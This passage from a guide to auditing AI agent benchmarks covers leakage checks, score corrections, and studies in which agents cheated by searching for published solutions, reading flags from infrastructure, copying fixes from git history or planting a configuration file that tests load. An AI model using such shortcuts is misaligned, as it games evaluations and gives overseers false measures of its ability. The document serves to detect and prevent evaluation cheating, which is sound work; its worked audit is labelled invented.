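| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| All five together | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

The results on BIXBench were probably mixed because the auditors saw only short summaries of the runs, whereas on ScienceAgentBench they saw complete programs. A summary can leave out the detail that exposes a fault. An auditor planning to use dynamic checks should therefore first make sure that the harness keeps full records.

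Adding a second model helped more than adding records of runs. On BIXBench, the best single model found 13 issues from the files alone, and the five models together found 20. That audit of 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. It produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor complaints, which someone then had to sort.

### What these figures say about leakage

Both tools look for every kind of defect in a task, and most of the defects they find are unrelated to leakage. Auto Benchmark Audit's instructions define a finding as a gap between the task description and what the tests require. They don't include a check for whether the agent can reach the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by nearly 10%. If most of the flagged tasks had leaked, removing them would have lowered the scores,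 because agents would have found those tasks easy.

The few leaks in the comparison sets were also hard for these tools to find. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers corrected 21 faults that could mislead agents or tests, and Auto Benchmark Audit, which read transcripts, had independently found 14 of them. It missed the leak in the `fix-git` task, whose container still held patch files that let an agent cheat. One of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench involved contaminated test data, and four of BenchGuard's five models missed it even when they had the agents' programs.

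These are only two cases, but they suggest that a general audit can't replace a search aimed at leaks. The comparisons support using both kinds of check, but they don't show what share of leaks either kind would find.

### Which check to run first

The best order for the checks depends on the class of leakage. The table compares the checks for each class, with costs relative to running an agent once on the whole benchmark.

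| Class | Best static check | What it misses | Best dynamic check | What it misses | Relative cost | Run first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between development and test | Search for duplicates; compare dates | Secret training data | Fresh tasks with a control model | Small effects | Static low, dynamic very high | Static |
| Test tasks that misrepresent the claim | Compare the selection with the claim | Differences that nobody recorded | A new sample of the real work | Rare kinds of work | Static low, dynamic very high | Static |
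| Privileged state | Trace each input; search files and git history | The web; faint clues in ordinary observations | Sealed re-run, or shuffling a field | Channels left open in both versions | Static low, dynamic high | Static, but transcripts if agents use the web |
| Reward channels | Trace what the scorer relies on | Tests that check the wrong thing | Null agent, then an adversarial run | Exploits that nobody tries | Null agent very low, tracing low, adversarial run high | Null agent |
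| Side effects | List what runs share; read the reset code | Outside services; undocumented behaviour | Plant a marker and look for it in another run | Channels without a marker | Both low | Static, then the marker at once |

Static checks usually come first because they take little effort and show the auditor what to look for in the runs. The exceptions are running a null agent, which takes even less effort, and checking for leakage through the web, which no list of files covers.

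For overlap, the dynamic check needs many tasks because small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues matched SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects and gave GPT-4.1 three guesses at a file each fix edited. In 100 pairs, the model succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the result was inconclusive. Narrowing the margin of error from 13 points to 5 would take nearly 700 pairs, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. The comparison tasks were also public before the model's training cut-off, so it may have memorised some of those too.

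Sometimes a dynamic result shows that a static check was incomplete. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compared error messages that a program can send to an agent. Every agent saw a note, meant for the experimenters, describing what a successful agent should do. The note raised the scores of agents that received less helpful messages, which hid part of the benefit of the better messages. The researchers discovered this only when closing another leak had less effect than they expected. They wrote a script that searches everything the model can see for the answers, and they recommend running it before every evaluation.

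### A worked audit

The following audit and its figures are invented, except for the $0.60 price of a static task audit and the scanner's error rates.

A company is choosing between two agents, A and B, to fix bugs in its private code. On a benchmark of 200 tasks from open-source projects, where both agents had internet access, A scored 72% and B scored 66%. The company's own bugs have no published fixes, so the claim conditions allow the agents to use documentation but not published fixes. One run of the benchmark costs $400 per agent. Since A leads by 6 points, the auditor decides at the start that errors below 3 points don't matter.

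Before running a model, the auditor runs the null agent and the reference solutions, which takes an hour and costs $10 in computing time. The null agent passes 4 tasks because the harness counts a crashed test as a pass. The reference solutions fail on 6 tasks. That fault lowers scores, so the auditor records it separately from the leaks.

A script then searches the containers for text from the reference solutions and for later commits. It produces 130 hits, which take four hours to read. Most are coincidences, but 40 tasks, a fifth of the total, contain the commit with the fix, so the auditor has to find out whether the agents used it.

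The auditor reads the harness for another eight hours and finds two problems. The tests run in the agent's container, and all runs share a package cache. The auditor plants a file in the cache during one run and finds it in the next, which confirms that information can pass between runs. The auditor gives each run its own cache and moves the tests to a fresh container.

A language model then audits the description and tests of each task, for $120. It flags 50 tasks, which take eight hours to review. Six have descriptions that reveal part of the fix, 30 have tests that reject correct solutions, and 14 are false alarms. Counting all 50 as leaks would have made the total more than eight times too high.

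Finally, the auditor spends three hours reviewing the choice of tasks. They resemble the company's work well enough, but all of them are older than both agents' training cut-offs, so they may overlap with the training data. Testing for overlap would be expensive, so the auditor leaves it until last. The work so far has taken 24 hours and cost $130.

Scanning the 400 existing transcripts costs $200 and flags 77. The auditor spends 13 hours reading the flagged transcripts and confirms that A retrieved the fix in 14 tasks and B in 3. In five of A's cases, the fix came from the web, where the file search could not have found it. Because the scanner detects about 70% of cases, the true number for A is probably around 20, or 10% of the tasks. That many cases could change the score by more than 3 points, so the auditor has to measure the effect.

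**Attacking the repaired scorer.** Before paying for new runs, the auditor spends $300 and four hours on an adversarial run to check the new container for gaps. The attacking agent passes every task by adding a configuration file that the tests load automatically. The auditor blocks such files, and on a second attempt the agent passes only two tasks, both with weak tests. The auditor then searches the text of the old transcripts and finds no sign that A or B ever added such a file, so the flaw had not raised either agent's score.

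To measure how access to the fixes affects the scores, the auditor runs each agent twice with the repaired scorer, once with the fixes available and once in a sealed re-run without them. The four runs cost $1,600 and take four hours of the auditor's time. Sealing lowers A's score by 9 points and B's by 1, so A's 6-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the company can no longer say which agent is better.

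If the auditor had started with these runs, they would have found the scorer's flaws afterwards and might have had to repeat all four runs. *AppSci-Bench* enforces a similar order. Before any scored run, a person reads the search hits and the team closes every leak found. The team then checks that the agent doesn't recognise the source benchmark and that nothing supplied in advance reveals what the task is testing.

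### When to stop

An auditor can stop when any remaining leaks would be too small to change the decision, or when the next check is too imprecise to help. In the example, the auditor spends another $200 scanning the transcripts of the sealed runs and 11 hours reading the flags, and finds no real violations. With 200 transcripts per agent and a sensitivity of 70%, the auditor can rule out a violation rate above about 2% for each agent with 95% confidence, which is within the 3-point limit.

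Checking the remaining problem, overlap, with 100 new tasks at $150 each would cost $15,000. The margin of error on the difference between an agent's scores on the old and new tasks would be about 12 points, too wide to separate two agents that are 2 points apart. The auditor therefore records overlap as unchecked. The auditor would decide differently if the company planned to announce that A fixes 60% of new bugs, because memorised fixes could make that figure wrong even if they helped both agents equally.

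The whole audit has taken 56 hours and cost $2,430, most of it for the four new runs. If the company wants to test a third agent a few months later, it can rely on the earlier file searches as long as the containers and harness haven't changed. It will still have to read the new agent's transcripts and should repeat the adversarial run with a stronger attacker.

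## Correcting the score and reporting what was checked

When an audit finds that an agent passed some tasks with leaked answers, the evaluator has to decide what score to publish. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and used a leaked answer in 20 of those passes. There are three main ways to correct the score of 60%:

| Correction | Corrected score | Success rate it implies on the 20 tasks without the leak |
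|---|---|---|
| Count the leaked passes as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | 0% (assumed) |
| Drop the affected tasks | 40 of 80, or 50% | 50%, the same as on the other 80 (assumed) |
| Re-run the 20 tasks sealed; the agent passes 8 | 48 of 100, or 48% | 40% (measured) |

Each corrected score equals (40 + 20*q*) / 100, where *q* is the success rate in the last column, and only the sealed re-run measures *q*.

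Counting leaked passes as failures gives the share of tasks that the agent passed without using the leak. This usually underestimates the agent's ability, because it could have solved some of the 20 tasks itself. It can also overestimate ability if the auditor missed some leaks. A scanner that catches 70% of leaked passes and finds 20 has probably missed about nine more. Counting leaked passes as failures makes most sense when the score should also reflect whether the agent kept to the rules. It is METR's standard method. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* allows agents internet access on some coding tasks, but gives an attempt a score of zero if the agent looked up the original fix.

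After the evaluator drops the affected tasks, the score measures only how well the agent does on the rest. If agents mostly use leaks on hard tasks, the remaining tasks are easier and the score is too high. Suppose agents A and B can each solve half of 80 ordinary tasks and none of 20 hard ones. A copies the answers to the hard tasks, so the evaluator drops them and A scores 50%. B tries the hard tasks without copying, fails them all, and scores 40%. To compare the agents fairly, the evaluator has to drop the same tasks for both.

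Dropping tasks also discards data, which can make the estimate less precise. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 5 to 40 hours when cheating counted as failure, and 13 to 11,400 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating.

A sealed re-run comes closest to the score the agent would get without the leak, although the seal can also block legitimate help or miss another channel. With only 20 tasks re-run, the corrected score of 48% has a margin of error of about 4 points from chance alone. Re-running only the leaked passes can make the score too low, because some will fail the second time by chance. It can also make the score too high, because an agent that looked for the answer only after failing gets a second chance to solve the task on its own. Re-running all 100 tasks avoids both errors.

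The three corrections can give very different scores. In Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% if its retrieved fixes were counted as failures, and about 71% if those tasks were dropped. Its sealed score was 73%.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding affected runs when violations are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. The choice hardly changes the score when violations are rare. For example, if an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and 2 of those passes are leaked, its score is 58% if they count as failures and 59% if the evaluator discards them. When violations are common, marking the affected runs as failures ensures that no agent gains by ignoring the rules, but the score may greatly understate what the agent could have done honestly.

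### Telling agents not to cheat

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent which shortcuts it may not take. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this at the security company Dreadnode. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, where the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. The agents had a command line and web search, and each model tried every challenge once under each of three prompts:

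- The *baseline* prompt gave no instructions about cheating.
- The *standard* prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and not to search the internet for the solution or read the flag from the surrounding infrastructure.
- The *severe* prompt listed forbidden actions, warned that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

The researchers used a model judge to check all 1,518 transcripts for cheating. The judge tended to miss signs of it in transcripts with more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, such as a competition's name in a web search. They ran the judge again on cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the rest. They excluded Grok 4.20's run with the standard prompt because it ended most tasks without doing anything, which left 1,495 transcripts.

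| Measure | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate (passes without cheating) | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and solve rate to cheating, and recommend the solve rate as a measure of genuine capability. But the solve rate counts every cheated pass as a failure, which understates what the models can do. In the same study, the models solved considerably more challenges honestly when told not to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges at baseline, only 8 of them without cheating. With the standard anti-cheating prompt, it passed 20, all without cheating.

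Cheating appears to have raised the average score by 5 to 7 points over the score with the severe prompt, depending on whether the remaining cheated passes count. This estimate is rough because the prompts may have affected more than cheating. Opus 4.8 solved only 14 challenges with the severe prompt, six fewer than with the standard prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can account for differences of up to four challenges.

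In the same data, the baseline score depends on which runs an evaluator drops. It is 31% if only the cheated passes are dropped, and 39% if every run with an attempt to cheat is dropped, including failed ones. The 31% figure still counts 89 failed runs in which the agent tried to cheat, and some of these agents might have solved the challenge if they had kept working on it. The 39% figure leaves out many of the hardest challenges, where cheating was most common. On two challenges, no model found an honest solution with any of the prompts, so all 10 baseline passes on them came from cheating.

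The instructions worked much better against web search than against other shortcuts. Runs with forbidden searches fell from 161 at baseline to 25 with the severe prompt, while runs with infrastructure probing rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that never probed at baseline did so under the severe prompt. Some models may have switched methods, but probing rose by only five runs, and most of the change in the proportions of searching and probing came from the drop in searching.

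It is also doubtful that the instructions made any model cheat more. Kouremetis (2026) writes in a blog post of the same title that the instructions backfired in four models, but the full paper treats the increases as noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from one cheated pass to two. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 challenges at baseline and 16 with the standard prompt. That run had unusually long sessions, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

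In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, adding either "Don't cheat!" or a request that the agent submit its own work. They also found that such instructions could substantially reduce cheating but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the request for its own work. They argue that an explicit ban hides how agents behave in ordinary use, where nobody lists every forbidden shortcut. That is a good reason to omit the ban when studying agents' conduct, but not when testing their ability, because an ability test needs an honest attempt.

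Rules can also be too strict. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench, its test of whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities, barred agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability online. Human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, so the new prompt allows this but still forbids looking up published analyses and exploits. It also warns that crashing the server without exploiting the vulnerability counts as failure. The clearer rules reduced false alarms from CAISI's transcript scanner.

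### Why earlier audits found so little cheating

Earlier audits of Cybench reported far less cheating than the 37.1% of successful runs in Dreadnode's audit. Stein and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. CAISI reported 0.3%, but as a share of all runs, which explains part of the difference. The comparable Dreadnode figure is 15% (78 of 506 baseline runs). Both gaps are still more than tenfold.

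Kouremetis and colleagues point out that they counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. That affects their 33.0% figure but can't explain the gap in passes. Some of that gap is probably due to their definition of a cheated pass, which includes any pass where the agent searched for a published solution, even if it found nothing and solved the challenge itself. CAISI counted only runs in which the agent solved the challenge with what it found.

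The agents differed too. CAISI's logs came from older models, of which only o3 and GPT-5 had successfully used online solutions. Its agents reached the internet through their coding tools, whereas Dreadnode's had a dedicated search tool, which makes searching for a solution an obvious step. Dreadnode also used only medium-difficulty challenges, while CAISI used all 40.

Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that earlier evaluations may already have told agents not to cheat. This doesn't fit CAISI's audit, because CAISI reports that its Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs.

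The UK's AISI found intermediate rates on its own cybersecurity tasks, which do have explicit rules. According to The Decoder, five recent models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 14.1%. In Dreadnode's study, its rate was 56.5% at baseline, 30.4% with the standard prompt and 8.7% with the severe one. The tasks were different, but these results suggest that rules and newer models both matter. Separating these causes from differences in detection would require applying Dreadnode's audit method to CAISI's old transcripts, which nobody appears to have done.

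### When to repair a benchmark and when to retire it

Correcting one agent's score doesn't fix the benchmark. If the fault is in the scorer, the benchmark's makers can often fix it without running any agents again. Terminal-Bench 4.1 keeps the tasks, instructions and agent environments of version 4.0 but runs the agent's code in a separate process during scoring, as an untrusted user. It also corrects tests that rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis rescored the agents' saved outputs with the new tests. Rescoring can't remove the effect of an answer that the agent read during the run, because the saved output already reflects that answer.

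Some leaks cannot be corrected. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because its audit had found many tests that reject correct solutions, and because the leading models it examined had seen at least some of the tasks in training.

To test for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. For the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

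The two faults make each other worse. One Django task has tests that require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version added this parameter, and used it. An equally capable model that hadn't memorised this would probably have failed. The strict tests therefore reward memorisation, and they affect the ranking more as other models solve more of the ordinary tasks.

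The benchmark also had little room left to show improvement. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, and those 82 make up 16% of the full 500. An agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Repairing the tests would have raised this ceiling, but the models would still have memorized the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation five months later after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied fixes from the git history.

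Others chose to repair SWE-bench Pro, including Dan and colleagues, and *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes such a repair. The different decisions are reasonable because the faults were different. An evaluator can delete git history, block websites and rewrite tests. OpenAI also found much less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

A benchmark is worth repairing if its makers can close the leak and check that the reference solutions still pass. If the answers are in the models' training data, or the repairs would replace most of the tasks, they should retire it, at least as a measure of how well agents solve new problems. A retired benchmark can still be useful, for example to check that a new version of an agent hasn't become worse at old tasks.

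### A reporting sheet for agent evaluations

Readers can judge a corrected score only if they know what the evaluator checked. In Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet, researchers answer 21 questions to argue that the test data never influenced training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the cases the claim is about. These arguments address overlap, privileged state and unrepresentative tasks, respectively. An info sheet for agent evaluations also needs questions about reward channels and side effects.

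Readers also need to know exactly what the evaluator ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about 10 points, and after an afternoon of reading they couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they graded 12 benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the costs and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave a permanent identifier for its container image.

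One person assigned these grades after a single reading, and some criteria fitted the papers badly. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, got zero for its harness because it tested models directly, without an agent scaffold. But the missing identifiers are still a problem, because a benchmark's makers can change an image without changing its name.

The sheet below adapts Kapoor and Narayanan's questions to agents and draws on Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers. The idea of stating the minimum evidence for each answer comes from *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). The combination is new and untested.

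| Subject | Question | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What situation does the score describe, and what could an agent read, use and change there? | Claim conditions that the evaluator wrote before the runs |
| System | Which model, scaffold, harness and container did the evaluator run, and when? | Exact versions, a permanent identifier for the container, the prompts, and the number of tries per task |
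| Overlap | Could developers have trained or tuned the agent on these tasks? | Task dates and a search for duplicates, or results on fresh tasks |
| Unrepresentative tasks | How did the makers choose the tasks, and how do these differ from the work in the claim? | The selection rules and a count of the tasks they removed |
| Privileged state | What could the agent read that the claim conditions exclude? | A search of the files and git history, the network rules, or the source of each observation field |
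| Reward channels | Could the agent change the scoring, or learn from it? | The null agent's score, where the scorer runs, and the result of an adversarial run |
| Side effects | What did the runs share, and what did the harness reset? | A list of shared resources and the result of a marker test |
| Transcripts | Who or what read them, and how many? | The reading instructions, the error rates on this benchmark, and the number of confirmed violations |
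| Correction | What did the evaluator do with affected and crashed runs? | The original score, each corrected score, and the number of tasks behind each |

"Not checked" should be an acceptable answer, because an evaluator who has to claim that every channel is closed will be tempted to guess. For the 100-task example, the entry for the correction might read: "Original score 60%. The agent used leaked answers in 20 passes. Counting these as failures gives 40%. Replacing them with the results of a sealed re-run gives an overall score of 48%. No runs crashed."

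Kapoor and Narayanan admit several limits to such sheets. Nobody can verify the answers without the code, data and computing environment. Wrong answers may falsely reassure reviewers, although a precise statement is easier to challenge than an omission. Authors and reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise subtle leaks. Because researchers' understanding of leakage will change, Kapoor and Narayanan number the versions of their sheet and plan to update it.

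Verification is harder with agents. A company can change or withdraw the model behind an online service, and then nobody can repeat the evaluation, even with all of its code. The transcripts may be the only remaining evidence of what the agent did.

### Audit trails and published transcripts

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of a manual review of the benchmark, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't mention, the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

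Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other evaluators can't rescore their agents on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants similar disclosure for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

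Published transcripts let outsiders find leaks that the evaluator missed. SWE-bench's public repository holds the logs of leaderboard submissions, so when the git-history leak was discovered, other people could assess its effect on past results. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. This slows its work, but asking the models whether they had tried to cheat would be unreliable, because they didn't consistently acknowledge it.

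Publishing transcripts has drawbacks. A successful transcript usually contains the solution, which can then leak to other models through training data or web search. The transcript excerpts in Kouremetis and colleagues' paper include the flags for two of the 23 challenges. Those flags were already public, but in a private benchmark, publishing them would have spoiled two tasks. Transcripts of cybersecurity tests may also contain working attacks, and a company may not want to reveal its prompts or its model's reasoning. Volume is also a problem, as Dreadnode's transcripts came to 5.6 billion tokens.

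CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest as a hidden test set. Evaluators who can't share transcripts could still describe their configuration and how they reviewed the runs. Another option is to give an outside auditor confidential access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal independent oversight.
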